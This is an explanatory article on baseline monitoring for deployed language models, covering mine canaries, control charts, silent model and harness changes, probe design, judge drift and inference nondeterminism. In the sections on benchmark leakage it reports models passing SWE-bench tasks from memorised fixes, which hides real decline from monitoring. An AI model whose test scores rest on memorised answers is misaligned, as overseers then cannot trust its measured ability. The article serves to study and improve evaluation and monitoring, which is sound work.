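# Baseline monitoring: recording normal performance so that later decline in an AI system can be detected

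## What a baseline is for, from mine canaries to control charts

Baseline monitoring means recording how a system behaves while it works normally, then comparing its later behaviour with that record to detect a decline. The baseline is the distribution of a measurement, meaning its typical value and usual scatter, recorded while there is good reason to believe the system is healthy. Factories have worked this way since the 1920s and medical laboratories since the 1950s.

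AI systems need baselines too, because of how people use them. A company that builds a product on a large language model usually holds no copy of the model. It sends text to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves the model, and gets text back. If the model gets slightly worse at reading invoices in March, nothing crashes and no error message appears. The company can notice the change only if someone measured how well the model read invoices in February. The usual way to do that is with probes, which are fixed prompts or tables of tasks that the company gives to the system repeatedly so that it can compare the answers over time.

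The canary in the coal mine is the familiar example of such a warning. Its history is more exact than the proverb and includes measurements.

### The mine canary

On 27 January 1896 an explosion went through three connected pits at Tylorstown in South Wales (Northern Mine Research Society, *Ferndale. Tylorstown Pit. Rhondda Fach, Glamorganshire*). John Scott Haldane, a physiologist at Oxford, examined victims' blood and reported to the Home Secretary in *The causes of death in colliery explosions and underground fires* (1896; French edition, *Causes de mort dans les explosions de mines et les incendies souterrains*, 1897). Almost all the gas deaths at Tylorstown were from carbon monoxide.

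Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the pigment that carries oxygen in the blood, about 250 times as strongly as oxygen does, so even a small fraction of it in the air gradually builds up in the blood. The victim feels little until the gas occupies about half the haemoglobin, and then the legs stop working. Haldane calculated that a man moving about in air with 0.1 per cent carbon monoxide reaches that point in roughly an hour, and in 0.2 per cent in half that time.

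Miners already carried flame lamps, which dim and go out when oxygen runs low. But the lamps keep burning in a fatal dose of carbon monoxide, and Haldane had no doubt that men had died because they trusted them. His colour test for blood could detect 0.01 per cent of the gas but needed daylight, so he proposed using a mouse, "or any other small animal", in a cage. A mouse takes up the gas about 20 times as fast as a man at rest. In 0.4 per cent carbon monoxide, a mouse lost consciousness after 5 minutes, while Haldane felt properly unwell only after half an hour. *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930) explains that small animals breathe far more air in proportion to their volume of blood.

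Canaries did not appear in Haldane's published work until the early twentieth century, according to Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’*, which also repeats a claim that Alpine miners kept them as early as the 1690s. The case for preferring them to mice came largely from the US Bureau of Mines. The Colliery Guardian (1913) printed the Bureau's results for air with 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide, and the next page of the article added results for a pigeon and a man.

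| In 0.25% carbon monoxide | Distress | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mouse | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Pigeon | slight signs at 11 minutes | not reported | not reported |
| Man, who left after 20 minutes | very sick an hour later | none | 8 hours |

The man walked out after 20 minutes with little discomfort. *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (Burrell and Seibert, 1916), a Bureau circular for miners, reports the same dose, exposure and eight hours of sickness for "one of the authors", so he seems to have been either Burrell or Seibert.

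The gap between the animals widened at a lower concentration. In 0.16 per cent carbon monoxide, a bird showed distress within 3 minutes and fell from its perch at 18 minutes, while a mouse was only slightly weak after an hour. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) reports from the Bureau's earlier work that canaries quickly show distress at 0.15 per cent, whereas mice show very little until about 0.20 per cent.

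The documents describe canaries mainly in rescue work, whereas popular accounts, such as Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine*, have miners taking one down routinely. Burrell and Seibert recommend mice or birds for parties exploring a mine without breathing apparatus after an explosion or fire. A British law of 1911 required mines with at least 100 underground workers to keep "two or more small birds", Mental Floss reports, but keeping birds on hand is different from carrying them to the coal face every morning. In July 1961 a minister was asked how long canaries could stay down a pit, and he replied that no statutory regulations governed their use below ground, according to Hansard's *Gas detection coal mines canaries*. The *Coal and Other Mines (Fire and Rescue) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1970* listed "small birds for testing for noxious gases" under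 rescue equipment. They also required rescuers to have a cage of birds, where practicable, at the base in breathable air from which they set out. The Bay of Plenty Beacon's *Canaries' Important Part In Protecting British Miners* (1949) describes the birds as members of staff at Britain's 35 mines rescue stations.

The best-documented use of birds in mines was after something had already gone wrong. Some may well have gone along on ordinary shifts too. The Irish Times' *Coal canaries to put their feet up* mentions "pit-face canaries and finches".

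Accounts differ on when British mines stopped using canaries. According to Smithsonian magazine, Britain outlawed them in December 1986. Nautilus' *When Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines* describes the 1986 event as the announcement of a plan to phase them out, and Bonney, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, cites a Daily Mail story of 2 January 1996 about canaries heading for retirement. *The Escape and Rescue from Mines Regulations 1995* (1995) had come into force five days earlier. Most likely, the phase-out began in 1986 and the last birds left the mines around the end of 1995.

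### What made the bird informative

The canary breathed the same air as the men, while the lamp burned in the same tunnel but responded to a different gas. A dashboard of response times and error rates is like the lamp, because it shows whether an endpoint answers, but a model can answer promptly and wrongly. A probe that checks the answers themselves can still miss a decline if it is sent to a different endpoint, or without the instructions that accompany real customers' requests. Like a canary left at the surface, it is not exposed to the conditions it is meant to monitor.

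The canary also reacted sooner than the person it protected. In air with 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide, it collapsed 17 minutes before the Bureau's man, who still felt fairly comfortable, walked out. Probes can give similarly early warning if they include tasks near the limit of what the system can do, where a small loss of ability is likely to cause the first failures.

Rescuers also knew what a healthy canary looked like. According to a 1905 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive, explorers at the Cambrian colliery took tame mice with them because recently caught wild mice were too excited by captivity to be reliable. But tame mice tended to sulk in a cage, according to a 1912 Texas newspaper quoted by Mental Floss, so observers were unsure whether gas or temper was affecting them. Similarly, a measurement that varies widely for unrelated reasons has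 a baseline so wide that a real decline can go unnoticed.

Finally, the bird's failure was easy to see. Mining Monthly's *Coal mine flashback* says that a poisoned canary sways on its perch and falls off, while a poisoned mouse struggles a little and squats. Even in a dark tunnel, a fallen canary needed no interpretation. With software, somebody has to create an equally clear signal by deciding beforehand which result counts as a failure and who must act on it.

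### Where the comparison stops

A canary detects an acute hazard, and the mine rescuers who carried one already suspected gas and were watching the cage. When a model gets worse over six months, the decline is gradual, and nobody already suspects a problem or is watching for one.

Even for carbon monoxide, a calm canary was rather poor evidence against slow poisoning, though it was good evidence against sudden collapse. Haldane found that a few hours in 0.07 per cent carbon monoxide, less than half the concentration at which canaries quickly show distress, made him dizzy on exertion and then gave him a headache that lasted twelve hours.

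A more important difference is that a canary leaves no record. Rescuers compare the bird with a healthy one from memory, which is enough to recognise a fall from the perch. Memory is not enough to detect drift, which is a gradual change in behaviour rather than a sudden one. If a model passes 90 of 100 probe tasks on average and loses half a task a week, each week's score will look like the previous week's. After twelve weeks, though, the average will be 84, and the number of failures will have risen from 10 to 16, an increase of 60 per cent.

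The choice of baseline also matters. A fixed baseline is a reference kept from the start, and measured against it, the loss in week twelve is 6 tasks. With a moving baseline, the observer continually replaces the reference with recent results. If the reference consists of the previous four weeks, it falls along with the model's performance, so the measured loss is 1.25 tasks in week twelve and still 1.25 in week thirty.

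Whether anyone could detect a gap of 1.25, or even of 6, depends on how much the scores vary when nothing is wrong. Working that out takes some statistics.

### Ordinary scatter and real change

Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell telephone system, faced this problem with manufactured parts. No two came out identical, and inspectors had to decide which differences deserved a hunt for the cause. He sketched the first control chart in a 1924 memorandum and set out the theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). His distinction was between two sources of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process, the sum of many small influences that nobody can usefully chase one by one. Special-cause variation comes from something having changed: a worn tool, a new batch of wire. (Shewhart wrote of "chance" and "assignable" causes. The statistician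 W. Edwards Deming popularised the names now in use.)

Language models have plenty of common-cause variation, some of it deliberate. A model produces text in tokens, often words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Engineers usually work with the log probability, the natural logarithm of that number, so 0.9 becomes about −0.11 and 0.5 about −0.69. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model then picks a token. At zero it picks the most probable one. At higher settings, an unchanged model can answer a question correctly on Monday and get the same question wrong on Tuesday.

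If each of 100 probes independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so most weekly scores will fall between 84 and 96. A single week at 86 is no reason to act, and a team that rewrites its prompt after every such week will mostly add more variation.

A control chart turns this into a rule. It plots the measurement over time with limits calculated from the baseline, commonly three standard deviations either side of the average (here 81 and 99). A point beyond either limit raises an alarm. In the baseline period, which the quality-control literature calls Phase I, the operator records normal behaviour and calculates the limits. In the monitoring period, or Phase II, the operator compares each new result with those limits.

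A process can stay inside the limits on its control chart for years and be bad throughout. For example, a model that gives wrong medical advice in exactly 10 per cent of cases every week is perfectly stable. The baseline only describes what is normal, so someone should judge separately whether normal is acceptable before recording it.

### False alarms and delay

Any alarm rule can raise a false alarm, when nothing has changed, or leave a real change unnoticed for a long time. The time between a real change and the alarm is the detection delay. For the canary in 0.25 per cent carbon monoxide, the delay was 2 or 3 minutes, short enough that the men could still walk out.

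Statisticians describe both faults with one quantity, the average run length, which is the average number of measurements before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. If measurements are independent and each has the same chance p of crossing a limit, the average run length is 1/p. If the scores follow a bell curve and the limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean, an unchanged process crosses them with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is about 370. On average, that gives one false alarm about every seven years with weekly readings, every year with daily readings, or every 15 days with hourly readings.

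If the model declines from 90 to 87, a drop of one standard deviation, the average run length falls to about 44 weekly readings, or ten months. Tightening the limits to two standard deviations cuts the delay to about 6 weeks, but false alarms then come every 22 weeks on average. No setting of this simple chart gives both quick detection and rare false alarms. A team can improve both by running more probes, which reduces the scatter, or by using a chart that combines current and earlier results. A CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, adds up successive deviations from the baseline so that small lasting shifts become visible. An EWMA, or exponentially weighted moving average, is a running mean that gives recent results more weight.

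Run lengths vary widely around the average. With an average run length of 370 readings, there is still about a 24 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100, so an early alarm is weak evidence that the limits are wrong.

### How a model can change while its name stays the same

Baselines matter more because the provider of a served model changes several parts of the system behind it while keeping the model's name the same.

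The innermost layer is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A provider can train the model further and offer the new weights under the old name. Many providers offer both a dated version, which they promise not to change, and a general name that refers to the current version. Customers who use the general name get new weights whenever the provider switches it to a new version.

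The harness is the software around the weights that turns a model into a product or an agent. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), the tools the model can call, and the rules for what it keeps in memory. Adding one sentence to the system prompt, such as "keep answers brief", can change every answer the product gives, even though the weights stay the same. The harness may belong to the provider, to the customer or partly to each, so a customer who sees a change should also check its own recent edits.

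A provider can save memory by reducing a model's numerical precision, which means rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8, so it runs on fewer chips. The rounded model is very nearly the same as the original, but how closely it matches depends on the rounding method and the task. A test of short factual questions may miss a loss of performance that appears in long calculations.

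Hardware can change a model's output even when the weights are identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of requests at once, may add in different orders. The difference usually has no visible effect. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, even at temperature zero, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

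Finally, requests sent to one model name may be routed to several groups of servers, or to several different models. Software decides where each request goes, and a provider might send questions that look easy to a cheaper model. If one group of servers has a fault, some customers see a decline while others, asking the same thing in the same hour, see none.

These changes can look alike from outside because they all move the probe scores. The scores can also move when the model has not changed, for instance because the program that grades the answers has. To guard against this, the operator runs the same probes on a reference system, a second system known not to have changed. If both systems' scores fall together, the operator should first suspect a problem with the measurement.

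### Two other canaries

Software engineers also use the word "canary" for a kind of staged release, and this use turns up in discussions of AI monitoring. In a canary release, the developer sends a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, compares their results with everyone else's, and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. The developer knows what changed and when, and compares the two versions side by side over hours or days. Baseline monitoring instead compares one service with its own past, and the people doing it often don't know whether anything has changed.

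A canary string is a unique run of random characters that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can search for the string and remove those files from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on files containing it, perhaps including the test itself. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, includes a canary string. These strings detect leaked test material rather than declining performance, but leaks are a problem for probes too. The Bureau of Mines found that mine canaries could collapse, revive and go back to work without becoming less sensitive. A probe does become less sensitive if its answers enter the training data, because the model may keep answering it correctly from memory after its general ability has fallen.

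## Choosing what to measure

Before writing any tests, a team has to decide whether it wants to detect any change in an AI system or only a decline in how well the system does its job. People often use one test for both, but a test can be excellent at detecting change and nearly useless at detecting decline.

### Change and decline

A team that wants to know whether a provider has altered a model at all needs a probe whose output shifts with even the smallest change to the model. The probe's content hardly matters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected a single step of further training by sending the letter "x" and recording the log probabilities of the next token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also tests only whether a model's parameters are the same on two dates. Neither test would show whether the model had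 become better or worse at reading invoices.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with copies compressed by rounding their weights to fewer bits. They distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how far a copy's behaviour has moved from the original's. Across seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, yet up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

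Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because wrong answers are less stable than right ones. A model that answers wrongly has usually given its top two options similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can swap them. In the largest Llama 2 model, one method of rounding to 4 bits changed 5 per cent of the right answers on a multiple-choice test and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it loses 30 of them. Of the 400 wrong answers, 53 change, and if a third of those become correct, the model gains 18. Its score drops by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

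In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) counted how often the most probable next token changed in 802 altered copies of 19 models. That rate closely followed the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original's and the copy's probabilities (the median ratio was 1.05). So an average total variation of 0.04 means that roughly 4 per cent of token choices change. But Felicio warns that a copy's closeness to the original does not reliably indicate its accuracy on tasks.

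A researcher who wants to repeat last month's experiment needs to know about any change, including an improvement. The company with the invoices mainly needs to know about decline. It can still run a cheap change test every hour, and run the expensive quality test when the first test detects a change. But a quality test that finds no decline is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because with 100 probes and an ordinary scatter of 3 points, a one-point loss can't be distinguished from the scatter.

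### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known attempt to measure decline in a deployed model shows how easily a test can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The abstract of its first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated those figures and called the result "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

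In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "yes" scores 100 per cent on such a test, and one that always answers "no" scores zero, though neither can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original paper offered no evidence of a loss of capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt).

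The paper's final version uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. The June figure supports the critics, because GPT-4 called nearly every number composite and so got almost all the composites right but only about 2.4 per cent of the primes, as in the first version. The March figure is harder to dismiss. If GPT-4 got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, as it did in the first version, it must also have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, whereas always guessing "prime" would have got none of them right.

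The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than nine in ten composites have such a factor. So the March version could apparently identify composites that had a small factor, but not those that didn't.

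GPT-4's score fell between March and June mainly because it stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. In March, it scored 59.6 per cent without that instruction and 84.0 per cent with it. In June, it scored about 51 per cent with or without it. When a model skips the steps, the test can't show whether it could still do them.

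The code test had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and sent each reply unedited to an online judge. GPT-4's successes fell from 26 to 5. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the judge could not run. Once the researchers stripped out everything except the code, the March version still solved 26 problems and the June version solved 35. (With 50 problems, a rise of 9 could be partly luck. A fall of 21 could not.)

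Which of those results is true depends on the user. In June, a programmer who copied code out of a chat window had a slightly better assistant, but a company whose software ran the replies automatically had a broken product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such customers get little comfort from knowing the capability still exists. Decline therefore has to be defined for a stated use, with the harness that use involves.

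Even where the study found a modest fall in accuracy, a larger share of answers had changed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, while 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. A hospital that had checked each of the March answers would have had to recheck about one in eight.

### Sensitivity to the change that matters

The all-prime test was extremely sensitive to the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no", which nobody meant to measure. Using equal numbers of questions with each correct answer removes most of that problem. Asking for all the prime factors of composite numbers only would remove nearly all of it, since a guess would then almost never be right.

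A team monitoring an AI system that extracts data from invoices should test cases that are likely to fail, such as totals that run over two pages or credit notes that look like bills. It should also test for different kinds of failure. If every test item contains a value to extract, a model that invents values for blank fields can still get a perfect score.

### Room for the score to move

Sensitivity also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a decline cuts the odds of success on every task by 40 per cent, where odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. A task with a 50 per cent chance of passing has odds of 1, which fall to 0.6, so the chance becomes 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent. The table applies the same decline to six sets of 100 independent tasks, where all the tasks in a set are equally hard.

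| Average score before | Average score after | Drop | Standard deviation before | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 84.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 70 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The same loss of ability is easy to see in the middle of the table but cannot be distinguished from random variation at either end. A team would need more than 1,400 tasks that the system passes 99 per cent of the time to get as clear a signal as 100 tasks from the middle of the table provide.

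A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50 per cent chance of passing it. This rule comes from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that calculates the chance of a right answer from the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. In the theory's simplest form, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, and it falls to half its maximum at about 15 and 85 per cent (Ndzomga, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise recommends tasks whose difficulty is close to the ability of the model under test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that many of its initial 5,255 test items gave little information about a given model, because nearly all models passed them or nearly all failed them.

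Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks with past pass rates between 30 and 70 per cent, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent and still ranked AI agents in nearly the same order. Those pass rates are averages over many agents, however, and a particular system may always pass a task that half of them fail. A team monitoring one system therefore has to select tasks using that system's own pass rate over repeated runs. The smaller sets also predicted agents' scores on the full benchmark much less accurately than their ranks, and Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark to monitor drift.

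Repeated runs need some randomness to be useful. At temperature zero, a model may get the same result on a task every time, so a score of 50 could come from 50 tasks it always passes and 50 it always fails. Running a few rewordings of each task shows which tasks are near the limit of the model's ability.

The score also needs to be well below the maximum. If an upgrade lifts a probe set from 70 to 99, much of a later decline will hardly show in the score, and the team will have to replace some of the probes with harder ones. Scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

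A few easy tasks are still worth keeping, but only as a check for serious faults. If a system has passed the same simple task every day for months and then fails it three times in a row, it has probably broken outright.

### A grader that stays the same

A program can grade a probe if there is one right answer or a set of tests for the code to pass. Teams often use a second language model to judge summaries and other free text, and providers update these models too.

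In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 as the judge scoring research proposals and changed nothing else. Of the proposals that had been in the top 30 per cent, 59 per cent dropped out of that group, and the new judge gave 93 per cent of all proposals the same score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested models as essay markers, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. A shift that size is more than twice the drop from 90 to 84 that a team might be trying to detect.

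Keeping the judge on one version helps only while the provider offers that version, and the essay researchers lost access to one in the middle of their study. *Who Drifted* (2026) therefore recommends anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The monitored system can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge has changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-marking just 20 essays was enough to catch 4 of the 5 shifts. Averaging several runs of the judge can't replace this check, because it makes the score steadier without correcting any bias.

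Storing every raw answer is also useful. If the team has to change its grader, it can run the old answers through the new one and recalculate the baseline.

Programs don't drift in this way, but they can be wrong from the start. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs with automatic tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. For monitoring, a constant fault is less harmful than a changing one, since it affects the baseline and the later score alike. But the system nearly always fails a task whose tests reject correct work, so that task belongs in the bottom row of the table and running it wastes money.

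A grader can also be too lenient. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes from AI agents. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68 per cent of human-written changes that the projects had merged). One common objection was poor code quality. An agent's code could become much messier without changing its test score.

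### Keeping probes out of the training data

SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from public code, so models can learn the answers in training, which was a more serious problem than faulty tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and found that all three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from later release notes.

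OpenAI also found evidence that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen before, and it stopped reporting the benchmark. It did not estimate how many points this exposure adds, so nobody can correct a score by subtracting the effect.

Leaked probes can completely hide a decline from a team that compares a system with its own past. Suppose a system passes 70 of 100 probes, and 40 of the probes then leak into the training data for the next version. The new version passes 38 of the leaked probes (95 per cent) from memory. On the other 60, its pass rate has dropped from 70 to 55 per cent, so it passes 33. The total is 71, so the monitoring chart shows a slight improvement even though the system's real ability has fallen by 15 percentage points.

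Splitting the test tasks into public and private sets can reveal whether the public ones have leaked into a model's training data. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 from private commercial code. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23 per cent of the public tasks and only 14.9 per cent of the commercial ones. The commercial code may simply be harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove leakage. A gap that widens from one model version to the next is much better evidence.

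OpenAI recommends password protection, canary strings and privately written tasks. However, a private or newer benchmark can still be poor. In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

A company's own probes can also leak through the provider, which sees every prompt sent to its endpoint. The team should check whether its contract lets the provider train on customers' requests. It can also keep the answer key on its own machines, so that only the prompts can leak this way.

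### Cost and resemblance to real use

The most realistic probes tend to be the most expensive. Ndzomga reports that one run of an AI agent through a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, with individual tasks ranging from $0.08 to $32. A weekly run at the median price costs about $8,500 a year. If the agent has an even chance on each task, the standard deviation of its score is 7 percentage points, so a small decline is hard to detect from one run. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many tasks, or about $34,000 a year.

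Short questions cost less to run, so a team can use hundreds of them, but they may bypass the part of the product that fails. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the agent's exact-match score was 1.2 per cent in March and 37.8 per cent in June. In at least one case the March model had found the correct answer, but the software around it couldn't read the wrongly formatted reply. Sending the same questions to the model alone would have missed that fault.

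A reasonable compromise is to run many short probes often and a few full tasks less often. Both should go through the same endpoint and harness as customers' requests, and both are best built from real requests with personal details removed.

### Side measures

Every probe run also produces other information that is easy to record, namely the length of the answer, whether the model refused, which tools it called and how long it took. These measures can show that the system has changed and often suggest where to look, but they rarely show whether it has got worse. In the prime-number test, the sharp drop in answer length was a better clue to what had happened than the accuracy figure.

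Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. If a system goes from 90 passes and 10 wrong answers to 84 passes, 10 wrong answers and 6 refusals, it has probably become more cautious rather than less able. Whether that is a decline depends on the request. Between March and June 2023, the share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 per cent, which its makers presumably wanted. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered also fell, from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent, which would have ruined a product that used it to simulate surveys. Some behaviours are too rare to show up in a hundred probes and need other methods.

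For agents, the number of tool calls can give early warning of decline. An agent that needs 14 calls for a job that used to take 9 may still finish it, but it is closer to running out of time or budget. Run time is less reliable because it also rises when the provider's servers are busy. Server load doesn't affect the number of tokens in the answer, so that can be counted instead.

Some of these measures vary even when the system has not changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8 per cent of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. The 27 per cent difference between the two versions means little without those figures for comparison.

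### Assembling a probe set

To detect decline, a team can build its probes as follows. The numbers are reasonable starting points for a system that handles short tasks.

1. Write one sentence that says what "worse" means for this use, such as "more invoices need correction by hand". Add a separate change test if any alteration at all would matter.
2. Collect about 300 candidate tasks from real requests and from past failures. Write new versions of any that have appeared in public.
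3. Write the grader and have a person check it on 50 answers, including some that are correct but oddly phrased. If the grader is a model, set aside 20 human-graded answers as anchors.
4. Run each candidate ten times through the real harness, at the temperature that customers get.
5. Keep about 100 tasks that the system passed between three and eight times, and ten that it passed every time. Read the ones it never passed, since some will be faulty.
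6. Lock away a quarter of the kept tasks and run them only occasionally, to check for leaks.
7. Store the prompts, grader, settings and raw answers together, with dates.
8. Run the chosen set afresh to record the baseline. The selection runs won't do: if most candidates were easy, some tasks got in because the system had an unlucky day on them, and their scores will rise on the next run without any change in the system.

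## Recording normal performance

Once a team has its probes and graders, it can start the baseline period. It freezes everything it controls, runs the probes repeatedly over hours and days, and estimates the average and the spread. Then it looks for odd results and regular patterns, and locks the record.

Marginlab, an independent tracker of coding agents, publicly monitors Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by running it on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro every day. In late January 2026, it reported a pass rate of 54 per cent over the previous month, from 655 runs, against a baseline of 58 per cent, and marked the fall as statistically significant. Programmers debated the result at length on the forum Hacker News. Judging whether the fall was real requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing has changed and how precisely Marginlab had measured the baseline.

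### Freezing what the team controls

The team should freeze the wording of every prompt, the temperature, the limits on time and answer length, the version of the harness, the machine that runs the tests, any software the tasks install, and the grader, and record a version number or value for each. *AI drift detection*, a page from AI Stupid Level's tracker of 25 models, describes a strict version of this rule. Whenever a test suite's configuration changes, the tracker restarts that suite's drift detector, which can't raise an alarm until it has ten days of new scores.

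Whether to freeze the harness depends on what the team is monitoring. According to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab always runs the latest release of Claude Code. That matches what customers get, but the score can fall even when the model hasn't changed.

A fault of this kind did occur in January. A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the Hacker News thread that a harness fault had gone out on 26 January and been rolled back on the 28th. Three days at 50 runs a day come to 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by 4 points on their own, those runs would have had to score about 17 points below the baseline. The fault therefore probably explains some of the fall, but could explain all of it only if it was severe. A second daily run with an old, frozen release of Claude Code would have helped to separate the effects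 of harness faults from changes in the model.

When Anthropic releases a new model, Marginlab pauses the comparison and collects a new baseline, because the old one records a different model's normal performance.

The team also has to decide in advance how to handle errors. A SWE-bench co-author pointed out in the thread that overloaded servers can affect the score, and others replied that this is what a customer wants to know. Both points are right, but they apply to different failures. If the endpoint refuses a request with an "overloaded" message, a customer would try again, so the monitor should do the same and count the retries separately. If the endpoint accepts the request but returns a worse answer, the monitor should count the task as failed.

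### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the scatter

Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, so it may answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He describes asking one model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

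Horace He shows that finishing order doesn't cause the differences in rounding, although the usual explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that produce a language model's answer don't depend on finishing order either.

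The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, does change. With a large batch, each core of the chip can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

The size of the batch depends on how many other customers are using the server at the time, which nobody outside can see. When He rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but a test that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the best rewritten version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a program for serving models, and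 reports two training runs that produced identical curves once the developers had removed the dependence on batch size.

This effect is mainly a problem for long answers, and a coding agent may write many thousands of tokens per task. Some people in the Hacker News thread cited He's article as a reason Claude Code might get worse under heavy load. Rounding explains why scores scatter around an average, but it has no obvious bias towards wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect it to lower the average by 4 points.

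### Running the same tasks every day

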